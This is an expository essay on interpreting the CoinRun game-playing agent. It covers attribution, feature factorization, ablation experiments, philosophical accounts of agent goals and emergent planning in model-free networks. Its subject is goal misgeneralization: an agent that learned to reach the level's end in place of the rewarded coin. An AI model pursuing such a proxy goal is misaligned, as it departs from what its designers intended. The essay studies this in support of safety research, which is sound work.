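They used attribution to find out which of these numbers matter to the critic. If $a$ is the layer's activations on a given picture and $F$ is the rest of the network up to the critic's output, the critic's estimate is $V = F(a)$. A simple method multiplies each activation by the slope of $F$ at $a$, but this goes wrong when an effect levels off. In an invented example, the estimate rises one for one with a coin activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the activation is 2, the slope is zero, so the method gives the coin no credit for the rise it caused.

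The researchers avoided this problem with a method called integrated gradients, which averages the slope along a straight path from no activation to the actual one:

$$\text{attribution} = \left(\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\,d\alpha\right) \odot a$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each activation is multiplied by its own average slope. In the example, the average slope is 0.5, so the coin gets an attribution of 1, which is the amount it added. The attributions for a picture always add up to $F(a) - F(0)$, the difference between the critic's estimate and what it would be if all the layer's activations were zero. A positive attribution means the activation raised the critic's estimate of the agent's chances, and a negative one means it lowered the estimate.

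This still leaves thousands of numbers for every picture. To reduce them, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization. They took a few thousand pictures from the agent's play and made a table $X$ with a row for every position in every picture and a column for every channel. The method then looks for two smaller tables with no negative entries whose product is close to the original:

$$X \approx WH, \qquad W \ge 0,\ H \ge 0$$

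Each row of $H$ is a "direction", a fixed mixture of channels, and $W$ gives the amount of each mixture at each position. The mixtures cannot cancel each other out, so each tends to represent something specific. Here, most directions were close to a single channel.

The researchers' last step was to label the 16 directions they had got from the layer's activations. For each direction, they looked at the patches of real game pictures that activated it most strongly and wrote a label by hand. They labelled one direction "Coin", and the other labels included short and long walls, the ends of platforms, saws and the edges of boxes.

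They also applied the factorization to the attributions, which gives more weight to features that affect the critic's estimate than to ones that are merely active. When they reduced the layer to four directions, these corresponded to saws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or an enemy moving right. None corresponded to either kind of wall. This result is probably the strongest piece of evidence for the coin view.

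The labels need some caution, however, because the patches show only the most extreme cases, as Hilton pointed out in a comment on the post by jbkjr and Langosco. Every example for one of the features contained a saw, yet during play the feature often responded to platforms with no saw on them. Similarly, a feature could respond only weakly to coins and still have coins in most of its top examples.

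### Why generated images didn't help

Another way to find out what a feature detects is to start with an image of random noise and repeatedly change the pixels in whatever way most increases the feature's activation. This often produces recognisable textures and objects in networks that classify photographs, but in the CoinRun network it produced featureless clouds of colour for every layer after the first. The researchers tried shifting the image slightly between steps, penalising extreme colours and optimising for different targets. They also retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated characters and objects, but none of these changes noticeably helped.

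They think the reason is that CoinRun doesn't require much visual ability. The game contains only a handful of visual patterns, so the network can identify an object from a small arrangement of pixels. Such shortcuts work on images from the game but behave unpredictably on the much wider range of images the program searches.

If they are right, the coin feature may detect only a few yellow pixels in a certain arrangement. This doesn't count against the coin view on ordinary levels, where that arrangement nearly always belongs to a coin. But it is then less certain that the network would treat a coin in strange surroundings the same way.

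### How a coin changes the critic's estimate

After labelling the features, the researchers could replay the agent's runs and see which objects raised or lowered the critic's estimate at each step. Coins usually raised it, and enemies usually lowered it.

An error by the network shows the effect of a coin more directly. The researchers searched for steps where things turned out much better or worse than the critic had predicted, and found one where its estimate jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single step. The estimate jumped because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin. The scene changes little from one step to the next, so the wall was presumably also in view just before and after the jump. If so, the apparent coin raised the estimate, rather than the wall.

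But the jump doesn't show whether the critic was responding to the coin itself or to the coin as a sign that the level was about to end. With a discount of 0.999 per step, an agent certain to succeed would have an estimate of 95 percent about 51 steps before the reward and 98 percent about 20 steps before it, so the jump is equivalent to the end of the level coming about 30 steps closer. Because coins appear only at the end of levels in this game, a critic that was only predicting when the level would finish would make the same jump when it saw a coin. The jump was also too brief to affect what the agent did.

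Attribution has the same difficulty in separating the coin from the end. The researchers give an example in which the estimate ought to rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. Let $c$ be 1 when a coin is visible and $w$ be 1 when a long wall is visible. A network could then add either of these amounts:

$$1c + 1w \qquad \text{or} \qquad 3c - 1w$$

At the end of every training level, $c$ and $w$ are both 1, so the two networks give the same estimate. But in the second network, the coin's attribution is three times as large as in the first, and the wall's is negative. A third network could give the same estimate by adding $2w$, without using the coin.

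The researchers suspect that correlations like this one explain why attributions sometimes have the wrong sign, such as a partly positive attribution for a saw. Langosco and colleagues also had trouble with the signs in their own agent and concluded only that the coin might be somewhat important to its critic. So the positive attribution is good evidence that the 2020 network makes some use of the coin, but its size is weak evidence of whether the coin matters more than the wall.

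### Removing features from the network

None of this connects the coin to the agent's actions. The best evidence for a connection is indirect and comes from experiments in which the researchers edited the network's weights to make the agent blind to particular objects.

If $v$ is the direction for some feature, the edit removes the part of the activations that lies along $v$:

$$a' = a - \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v$$

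The researchers built this subtraction into the weights of the next layer, so the rest of the network never received the feature. Because each direction was close to a single channel, the edit was nearly the same as disconnecting that channel. They made one network blind to saws and another blind to enemies moving left, and ran each on 10,000 levels. They also ran the original network with the saws still in the game but invisible. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent failed, grouped by what it ran into.

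| Network | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, saws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the saw feature made the agent about 34 times as likely to die on a saw and left its other abilities intact. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies also increased deaths from right-moving ones, perhaps because enemies can turn around.

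The researchers had identified these features by their effect on the critic, yet removing them changed what the actor did. So features in this layer can drive behaviour, and the coin feature might too, since it was found in the same layer by the same method.

Removing the saw feature had only about 39 percent of the effect of making the saws invisible, and further rounds of editing did not raise this above about 50 percent without damaging other abilities. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting saws, and it may also have ways of detecting coins besides the coin feature.

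However, the published edits blinded the agent to hazards, not to coins, and there is reason to expect coins to be different. An agent that doesn't react to a saw dies, so training has to connect the saw detector to the actor. An agent that keeps going right will normally run into the coin at the end of the level without reacting to it, so there was much less pressure in training to connect the coin detector to the actor, even if the detector was useful to the critic.

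For the same reason, removing the coin feature and counting completed levels would be a poor test. The agent would probably still finish nearly all of them, whatever it was aiming at. A better test would compare the actor's probabilities with and without the feature when a coin is in view. The experimenter would have to remove the feature only at the coin's position, because it also responds to the horizontal-speed square in the corner when the agent is running right at full speed. Removing it everywhere would disturb the agent's information about its own motion.

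Experiments on maze games give the coin view some support, since they show that changing a network's activations can change what an agent pursues. *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent with a five-layer network modelled on Hilton's. It plays Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent must collect up to three coloured keys in a fixed order and then a gem. In a test maze without locks, the agent took the blue key first 93 percent of the time. When the experimenter added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it switched to the green key 94 percent of the time and could still navigate. The summary also describes an earlier study of an agent trained to find cheese in mazes, in which researchers found "cheese channels" and could redirect the agent by changing them.

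The cheese channels are a closer parallel to a coin feature than the Heist key channels are, because the Heist network distinguished keys by different levels of activity in the same channels and didn't have a separate channel for each key. The Heist agent also had to locate its keys in new mazes throughout training, whereas the default CoinRun agent never had to locate the coin.

### A coin that was always at the end

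The researchers noticed that the layer that detects objects had the most recognisable features, and that objects are also what varies most between CoinRun levels. The level generator rearranges saws, enemies and boxes, but draws them with the same few images and moves them by the same simple rules. This led to their *diversity hypothesis* that recognisable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level. A network trained on data with little variety can succeed with features that work only on those data, so training doesn't push it to learn more general ones. The researchers don't expect diversity always to be enough, because a feature also has to be relevant to the task.

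To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers independently judged how many of each agent's features made sense. On average, 20 percent did with 100 training levels and 84 percent with 100,000. Over the same range, the agents' success rate on new levels rose from about 63 to 99 percent. With only 100 levels, the critic's estimate rose smoothly as the agent moved along, as if the network had memorised how many steps were left, and its features picked out irrelevant things in the background. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. The researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

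The hypothesis suggests why an agent that aimed at coins might run past one. During training, the coin's surroundings varied in some ways, but it was always at the end of the level, against a wall. The network needed to tell coins from saws, but it was under little pressure to represent "coin" separately from "end of the level".

The network can easily blend the coin with the wall beside it, because each position in the object layer draws on a patch up to 24 pixels across, more than a third of the picture's width, which is big enough to contain both. An apparent coin detector could therefore be partly a detector of coins next to walls. The background shape that set it off was next to a wall, which fits this suspicion, though one example is weak evidence. On moved-coin levels, jbkjr and Langosco found signs that the network's response to coins depends on context.

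A coin behind the agent is a further problem. The character is always in the middle of the picture and the coin was always ahead of it in training, so no coin ever appeared in the left half. The convolutional layers use the same detectors everywhere and probably respond to a coin on the left. But the later layers have separate weights for each position, and the weights for the left half were never trained with a coin there. This could explain why the agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained kept jumping against the end wall instead of turning back for a coin behind it. On the coin view, that agent would have wanted the coin but not learned to act on seeing one to its left.

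Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, found a similar gap in networks that had far more direct training on the coin. These networks predicted the reward from two successive pictures of the game and didn't play it themselves. On ordinary play, their average squared error was about 0.04, against 0.92 for always guessing the mean. Filan then edited 16 pairs of pictures in which the character reaches the coin. When he put the coin above the character, so that the character jumped up into it, the predicted reward fell from 9.7 to 0.15 in one network and to 0.3 in another, although the correct answer was still 10. The networks had learned to recognise the usual way of touching a coin, but apparently hadn't learned to recognise contact with a coin in general.

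Some of Filan's other edits give the coin view more support. When he extended the platform beyond the coin, so that it no longer ended in a wall, the networks' predictions didn't seem to get worse. So networks can learn to rely on the coin without the wall, even from levels where the two always occur together. But Filan's networks were trained on a task that encourages this, unlike the agent's critic. They had to distinguish the step when the character touches the coin from the steps just before it, when the wall is already in view but the reward is still zero. The critic only has to predict that a reward is coming, and the wall predicts that as well as the coin does.

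The coin view can explain why the agent ignores moved coins only if the network doesn't properly recognise or use a coin away from the end of the level. But the more the network's coin feature depends on the end of the level, the less reason there is to say that the agent aims at the coin rather than the end. The feature would have to be specific enough to give the agent a separate goal, yet so dependent on context that the goal has almost no effect once the coin has moved. Such a feature is possible, but the 2020 findings don't show that the agent has one. In *200 COP in MI*, a list of research problems, Neel Nanda proposed building on the 2020 techniques to see whether they could predict that the agent would go to the end.

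A little variety in training produces agents that clearly go for the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the tendency to run past it. Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the last fifth of the level, and the resulting agent went for coins anywhere. These experiments show that a network of this kind can learn to aim at the coin with only a little variety in training. They don't show that the default agent is almost a coin-seeker already and needs only a small push, as someone who favours the coin view might infer, because they trained new agents with varied coins instead of giving a default agent extra practice. Also, 2 percent of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels, which gives an agent plenty of chances to learn that running past the coin earns no reward. In the maze game, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues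 had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before agents stopped relying on its usual location.

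## The view that the agent has no intentions

The default agent may not be aiming at anything. Its trained network receives one picture and returns a probability for each action. It keeps nothing from the previous picture, its weights no longer change, and nobody gave it a way to predict what would happen if it jumped. On this view, saying that the agent is trying to get somewhere is shorthand, as when people say that water wants to run downhill. Training produced an elaborate habit that continues in levels where it no longer leads to reward.

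Researchers call an agent like this model-free because it learns by trial and error and has no built-in model of the world for predicting the results of its actions. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) write that, once trained, such an agent looks up an action for the current situation without reflection.

The sceptic can explain why the agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin behind it without asking what the agent wanted. On this view, the agent was following a habit that fails in unfamiliar places. The argument rests on the type of network, so it also applies to an agent of the same design that was trained with the coin in varied places and does go for the coin. The sceptic therefore has to say that neither agent has an aim, and find another way to describe the obvious difference between them.

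### Predicting the agent from a goal

The best-known reply comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He called this method the intentional stance. An observer treats the system as rational, decides what it believes and wants, and predicts that it will do whatever makes sense given those beliefs and desires. Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts anything that people can predict in this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". On this view, the agent may have a goal even if the sceptic is right about the network.

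This justifies ascribing a goal only when doing so predicts behavior well. Stephen Stich's critique, *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), quotes Dennett as saying that some computers qualify because the intentional stance is the most efficient way to predict them. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three of Dennett's examples in *Agents and Devices*. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws explain directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a computer that plays games, for which they use the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well without searching through future moves. Describing it mechanically takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary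 weights, while "it wants to win" is very short.

The AlphaGo example answers the sceptic's first point, since that network is also purely reactive. But the CoinRun agent is easier than AlphaGo to describe without mentioning intentions. The rule "press right, and jump or wait when something is in the way" predicts much of what the default agent does, whereas nobody can predict good Go moves from a one-line rule. The agent resembles AlphaGo in how it handles hazards, where any rule needs many exceptions, but it is closer to the thermostat in how it chooses its direction.

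In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett suggests a further requirement, that a goal should unify behaviours that the underlying mechanism does not. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and its physiology is unlikely to reveal what those behaviours have in common, which is the goal of getting food. A thermostat has one mechanism and one switch, so by this standard there is little reason to say it has a goal.

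In the network that *Understanding RL Vision* examined, removing the saw feature made the CoinRun agent much worse at avoiding saws but no worse at avoiding enemies, so different parts of the network seem to handle different dangers. These parts all keep the character alive and moving along the level. That supports ascribing some goal to the agent, but doesn't show that the goal includes reaching the end of the level.

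### A goal without a desire

Shah and colleagues based their definition of a goal on the intentional stance, so it depends only on whether a model performs a task well without further training, not on whether it represents the goal or wants to achieve it. A model can therefore have different goals in different settings. Once the coin is moved, the default agent's behaviour is still consistent with the goal of reaching the end of the level, but no longer with the goal of collecting the coin. For their own examples, they also require the task to be non-trivial and the model's score to be close to the best possible.

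This is a thin notion of a goal. Shah and colleagues extend it to image classifiers, including one that was more likely to label a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. They say one can interpret this classifier as having the goal of detecting rulers, but few people would say it *intends* to detect them. Having a goal in this sense doesn't give an agent an intended outcome, so the sceptic can accept their whole account of CoinRun and still deny that the agent has intentions. The thin notion may still be enough for safety purposes, since the damage an agent does depends on which task it performs.

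### Comparing goals with rules

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between the two kinds of description into a calculation, and Langosco and colleagues later built their definition of goal misgeneralization on it. A system counts as an "agent" if a goal explains its behaviour better, and as a "device" if a direct rule from inputs to outputs does. As before, let $P_{\text{goal}}(\tau)$ and $P_{\text{rule}}(\tau)$ be the probabilities of a trajectory $\tau$, averaged over many goals and many rules. If the two kinds of explanation start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

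$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{P_{\text{goal}}(\tau)}{P_{\text{goal}}(\tau) + P_{\text{rule}}(\tau)}$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a small grid world with four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons, allowing for some rate of mistakes. Each possible rule determined the next move from the previous move and the kind of cell directly ahead, which still allows more than 100 trillion different rules.

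A straight path to a balloon was classified as an agent's behaviour. So was a clumsy path that took 66 steps where 36 would have done, because following a simple rule was unlikely to lead to that balloon at all. Running in circles and following the walls were both classified as a device's behaviour. The rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" explains the wall-follower's path better than a desire to avoid walls does.

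Langosco and colleagues ran a version of the test on a 20-by-20 grid, where the goal could be any square the agent could reach. Their results are negative logarithms of the two probabilities, so the explanation with the smaller number is the better one.

| Type of path | Goals | Rules | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the old position after the goal has moved (misgeneralized goal) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
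| At random, unless it crosses a familiar path (failure of skill) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the misgeneralized goal, the gap in log probability is 15.9. Orseau and colleagues use natural logarithms, so goals make the path about eight million times as probable as rules do. For the failure of skill, rules make the path about 14 times as probable as goals do.

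Langosco and colleagues constructed these paths rather than taking them from a trained network, and they designed the misgeneralizing "policy" to be the shortest route to the goal's old position. The test therefore detected goal-directed movement that they had built in. This shows that the method works in a simple case, but it isn't direct evidence about CoinRun, where they didn't do the calculation. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their original method only in small grid worlds.

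### Why the priors matter

The result also depends on which rules the test includes. In the grid, a rule could respond only to the cell directly ahead and the last move, so it had no good way to head for a distant square. In CoinRun, an agent can run right by responding to whatever is nearby, much like following walls, which the test classified as a device's behaviour. If someone ran the test on CoinRun with "press right and jump over obstacles" among the rules, it might well classify the default agent as a device too.

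The weights matter as much as the list. For one goal $g$ and one rule $d$, with prior weights $w(g)$ and $w(d)$,

$$\frac{P(g \mid \tau)}{P(d \mid \tau)} = \frac{w(g)}{w(d)} \times \frac{P(\tau \mid g)}{P(\tau \mid d)}$$

If "get as far right as possible" and a detailed rule predict the same movements, the last fraction is 1, and which is more probable depends only on the prior weights. Orseau and colleagues discuss one option for setting these, which is to halve a description's weight for every extra bit it takes to write down. In an invented example, the goal takes 10 bits and the rule takes 30, including its exceptions for saws, enemies and lava, so the goal is about a million times as probable. If the observer has a more compact language for hazards and can write the same rule in 8 bits, the rule is four times as probable as the goal, even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

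The goal is also short partly because it leaves out the calculation needed to predict the agent's actions. To predict a jump from "get as far right as possible", an observer has to know how the character moves and where the enemies are going, and then work out the best action. Orseau and colleagues note that their method doesn't count this calculation against the agent explanation. They warn that, as a result, everything may look like an agent under one choice of prior, and they suggest penalizing goals to compensate. They also accept that judging whether something is an agent is subjective, since it depends on what the observer already knows. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define.

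Some such restriction is unavoidable. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) shows that every system has at least one description in terms of a goal and beliefs, though it may be a trivial one. It also shows that a system's behaviour is the *only* best way to achieve some goal exactly when the system is deterministic. The default agent picks each action at random according to its probabilities, so its behaviour is not the only best way to achieve any goal. An otherwise identical agent that always took the most probable action would have such a goal. It would be odd if that small change gave the agent an aim, so having a goal that fits its behaviour in this way can't be what gives a system an aim. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents in the way that Orseau and colleagues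 propose.

Other researchers grade intention toward a particular outcome instead of classifying the whole system. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) uses two measures, also described by Cano Córdoba (2025) in *Towards Responsible AI*. The first is how much the agent could affect whether the outcome happens. The second, the "intention quotient", is how close the agent's decisions come to the best ones for bringing the outcome about. If the agent had enough influence, a high quotient counts as evidence that it acted intentionally and a low one as evidence that it didn't. When the result is unclear, the method generates similar counterfactual scenarios and averages over them.

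This quotient could usefully summarize the moved-coin results. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained got the coin in about 59 percent of levels, presumably far fewer than a good player would, so its quotient for the coin would be mediocre. But on ordinary levels the quotient would be high for both the coin and the end. It would also be equally high for an agent that wanted an outcome and for one whose habits happened to produce it, so it would not capture the distinction the sceptic is asking about.

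### Including the training environment

Ashton and Franklin argue that a model-free agent can have intentions, provided we consider it together with the environment it learned in. They start from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's definition, under which a person acts with the intention of bringing about X if they want X, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief.

In Ashton and Franklin's version, the reward takes the place of wanting. If jumping led to the rewarded outcome more often than standing still did, training made jumping more likely. The agent now jumps because of that experience, and this takes the place of acting on a belief. Ashton and Franklin admit that this may stretch "belief" too far, since an agent without a model can't know whether the outcome is possible from where it is.

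One defence of the claim that the agent has intentions compares its behaviour with human habits. A driver who brakes at a red light usually doesn't deliberate, but still brakes intentionally. This is a good reply to the view that intention always requires planning at the moment of action. But the defence relies on the philosopher Schlosser's account of habit, which also requires a conscious intention, either now or in the past. The driver once learned to brake on purpose, but there is no reason to think that the CoinRun agent ever did anything comparable, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent has intentions.

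Their version of Duff's definition is also hard to apply to the default agent. Only the coin earned a reward, so the agent would have to want the coin. But the moved-coin experiments call into question whether an agent comes to want what earned the reward. If the reward settled what the agent wants, goal misgeneralization would be impossible by definition. The parts about belief don't help decide between the coin and the end of the level either, because running right led to both on every training level that the agent completed.

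Duff also proposes a test of failure, under which a person intends those effects whose absence would make the action a failure in their own eyes. Ashton and Franklin suggest adapting this test to agents with a value function. A drop in the critic's value estimate could stand in for disappointment.

The CoinRun data allow a rough version of this test. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's average estimates on 950 pictures and found that a visible coin made no discernible difference, so missing a coin probably doesn't lower the estimate. The estimate was lower after the character had gone through the passable wall and left the end behind. If that drop counts as disappointment, the agent intended to reach the end, which is the opposite of what the reward implies. But the actor walked through the wall anyway, and disappointment that doesn't affect what the agent does is weak evidence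 of what it intended.

### Planning in a network that nobody built to plan

The sceptic also assumes that a model-free network doesn't plan. Work on the game Sokoban has shown that the training method alone isn't enough to tell whether a network plans. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a model-free network that had learned to play the game. The paper counts the network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

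The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's activations, which way the agent would next push a box off each square. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to abandon routes that were blocked, and its routes became more accurate when the researchers made it stand still for five steps before acting.

Bush and colleagues then changed the activations to make the agent take the longer of two paths. This worked in 90 to 99 percent of attempts, depending on which layer they changed, compared with roughly 30 percent for random changes of similar size. Getting the agent to push a box along a longer route worked in 56 to 81 percent of attempts.

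Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a network of the same design. They found 59 "path channels" that store future moves. Erasing what these channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by about 58 percent, compared with about 11 percent for the other 37 channels. The connections between the path channels encode how each move changes a position, so the network had learned part of a model of the game even though it was trained by a "model-free" method.

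Those networks have memory and process each picture several times, unlike the default CoinRun agent. But Bush and colleagues also studied a Sokoban network without memory, which passes the current board once through 24 blocks of layers. They found preliminary evidence that it builds and revises a plan from one layer to the next, and they could steer it by changing its activations. A network can apparently make a new plan from each picture, so the lack of memory doesn't rule out planning either.

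None of this shows that the CoinRun agent plans. The moved-coin experiments and *Understanding RL Vision* didn't look for plans, and Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't address whether a trained network runs an optimization process. There is less reason to expect planning in CoinRun than in Sokoban, because Sokoban players see the whole board and do badly if they don't think ahead, while CoinRun players see only part of the level and can nearly always succeed by going right with good timing. Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

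Planning over short distances is more plausible, since jumping a chasm safely can depend on where an enemy will be when the character lands. Researchers could look for it with the same methods, by checking whether the network's activations predict the character's landing place several steps ahead and whether changing them makes it land elsewhere. If both are true, the sceptic would be wrong about small aims, such as landing on a particular crate. It would still be unclear whether the agent jumps there to reach the end, get further right or get the coin, because the coin and the end are both off the screen for most of a level.

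## Whether a coin detector shows that the coin is wanted

Nobody has found a plan inside a CoinRun network, but researchers have found a coin feature. It is tempting to reason that an agent whose network detects coins must want them. That argument runs through two intermediate steps, which makes four separate claims:

1. The network detects coins, so some pattern in its hidden activations goes with coins on the screen. The labelled picture patches from the 2020 network are evidence for this.
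2. The critic's estimate depends on coins. The attributions are evidence for this, and so is the background shape that the 2020 network mistook for a coin.
3. The policy depends on coins, so the action probabilities would change if the coin vanished. The invisible-coin test that Shah and colleagues ran is evidence about this.
4. The policy acts in order to get coins. It would then head for a coin wherever it lay, using whatever moves the level required.

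Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to read information off a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point in a study of language models in strategic games. A coin on the screen is already visible in the pixels, so a probe could probably find it in the first layer of a network that had never played the game.

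A coin can also change the critic's estimate without changing the policy. In the 2020 network, both use the same last hidden layer of 512 numbers, $h$. The critic's estimate is $V = w \cdot h + b$, and the nine action scores are $Uh + c$, where $w$, $b$, $U$ and $c$ are fixed weights. Suppose a coin on the screen changes $h$ by $\Delta h$. The estimate then changes by $w \cdot \Delta h$, but the action probabilities stay the same if

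$$U\,\Delta h = k\,(1, 1, \dots, 1)$$

for some number $k$, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. That is eight conditions on 512 numbers, which leaves at least 504 dimensions in which a coin could move the estimate and have no effect on how the agent plays.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) found a similar gap when it mapped which parts of a picture influenced a learned reward function. Multiplying every reward by a large positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, but swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can change it a great deal. In the game Seaquest, removing the score from the screen made the learned reward much noisier, but a policy trained on that reward still did better than random. So a feature can strongly affect an estimate of how well things are going while having little effect on what the agent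 should do next.

### The 2020 tools on moved-coin levels

In the 2021 forum post that first described the experiments, Langosco's team tried the 2020 tools on moved-coin levels. They were puzzled that the published 2020 network seemed to value coins but still ran past them. Coins had usually received positive attribution on ordinary levels, but they generally received none on moved-coin levels.

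The team also repeated the feature search using play from levels with randomly placed coins. In the original study, a single feature had accounted for the coins, but now coins appeared in the example patches of several features, along with saws in some and coloured ground in others. No feature seemed to pick out coins regardless of their surroundings. The team called these results somewhat inconclusive, since the network was evidently sensitive to coins but they couldn't tell how.

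The new search looked for the patterns that best summarised new pictures, but did not test whether the old coin feature still responded to coins in them. The network may therefore still have a detector for coins in general. If it doesn't, the coin view is hard to defend, because "wanting the coin" would then have little inside the network to refer to.

Hilton raised this problem in his comment on the post. The team had used the moved-coin levels both to choose the features and to calculate their attributions. He suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels instead and calculating attributions on the moved-coin ones, where the old coin feature might still have some influence, but too little for the search to select it.

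The mismatch between the two game versions, which Hilton also pointed out, took the network further from the conditions it was trained in than the team may have realised. Some of the lost attribution could be due to the missing speed squares. The 2020 researchers had published networks for both versions, so it would be possible to separate the effects of the two changes.

Hilton points out that attribution can drop for two reasons, since it multiplies a feature's activation by its average influence on the critic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coin at the end of a level has an activation of 2 and an average influence of 0.5, for an attribution of 1. On a moved-coin level, the attribution falls to 0.2. The activation may have fallen to 0.4 because the early layers don't respond properly to a coin away from the wall. Or the activation may still be 2 while the influence has fallen to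 0.1, because the later layers give less weight to a coin in the middle of a level. Hilton expected a mixture of the two and thought it worth checking.

The difference matters for what the agent wants. An agent whose early layers miss the coin could still be after coins and fail to notice this one. If the early layers respond to the coin as strongly as ever but the later layers don't use that response, this suggests that the agent detects the coin and isn't after it.

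Hilton's caution that example patches exaggerate applies to the 2021 search as much as to the 2020 label "Coin". Some features that had coins in their patches may hardly respond to coins.

None of this changed Hilton's view that the agent is heading for the end of the level. His objections were to conclusions about the inside of the network, so they don't contradict the case for this view, which is based on the agent's behaviour.

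### What raises the critic's estimate

The forum post also reports how the critic's estimate changed during one run on a moved-coin level. The estimate may have risen slightly in response to the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall. One run is weak evidence, but Langosco and colleagues ran a larger test for the conference version of their paper.

Across 950 pictures from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without, the critic's average estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage, even at the end, where it had been in every training level. The critic apparently predicted the reward from the surroundings, without needing to see the coin that produced it.

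That seems to conflict with the result from the 2020 network, whose estimate rose by three percentage points when it mistook a background shape for a coin. But the two networks were trained for different lengths of time on different versions of the game. Since training rewarded relying on coins and relying on walls equally, the 2020 critic may have come to rely partly on coins and the other almost entirely on walls.

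The test could also have missed a small effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 950 pictures fell into six equal groups, and that the estimates within each group had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The difference between two group averages would be uncertain by about 2.2 points either way, so a three-point effect like the one in 2020 would be barely detectable, and it would be missed if the standard deviation were 20 points. Comparing each picture with a copy in which only the coin is erased would be much more sensitive, because the rest of the scene would stay the same.

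Langosco and colleagues also made maps of which pixels influence the critic most. For each picture, they calculated how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the estimate, then blurred the result. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, on both training and test levels. Coins, enemies and saws stood out only occasionally.

These maps are weaker evidence than the 950 pictures. They use the slope at a single point, so they can miss a coin whose effect has already levelled off, a problem that integrated gradients avoids. The blur also mixes neighbouring pixels, so it can mix the coin with the wall, which is right next to it in training. Langosco and colleagues concluded from the maps only that the wall appears more important than the coin.

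Still, the maps and the averages agree, and they come from the kind of agent whose behaviour is in dispute. For that agent, they remove most of the support that the critic gave the coin view. They don't show what the *actor* responds to. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the actor walked straight through the place to which the critic assigned the highest value, so the critic's values don't reliably indicate where the actor is heading.

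### Editing the coin feature

To find out whether the policy uses the coin feature, an experimenter would have to change the feature and watch what the agent does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, explains that removing a feature tests whether a behaviour needs it under the conditions tested, while adding one tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour in a given context.

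Removing the coin feature on moved-coin levels would probably teach us little. Shah and colleagues have in effect already run a stronger test by making the coin invisible, which hides it from every detector in the network, and the default agent's average reward hardly changed. Removing one feature should have even less effect, especially if the network has other ways of detecting coins. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of personas in language models, found in a preliminary check that removing a single feature rarely changed even behaviour known to be tied to it.

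Adding the feature is more promising because it could separate Hilton's two explanations. The experimenter would take a level in which the agent runs past a moved coin and raise the coin feature, at the coin's position, to the strength it normally has beside the end wall. If $\pi$ is the original policy and $\pi'$ the policy after the edit, the size of the change on a picture $x$ is

$$D(x) = \sum_a \pi'(a \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi'(a \mid x)}{\pi(a \mid x)}$$

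which is zero if the edit makes no difference to the actions.

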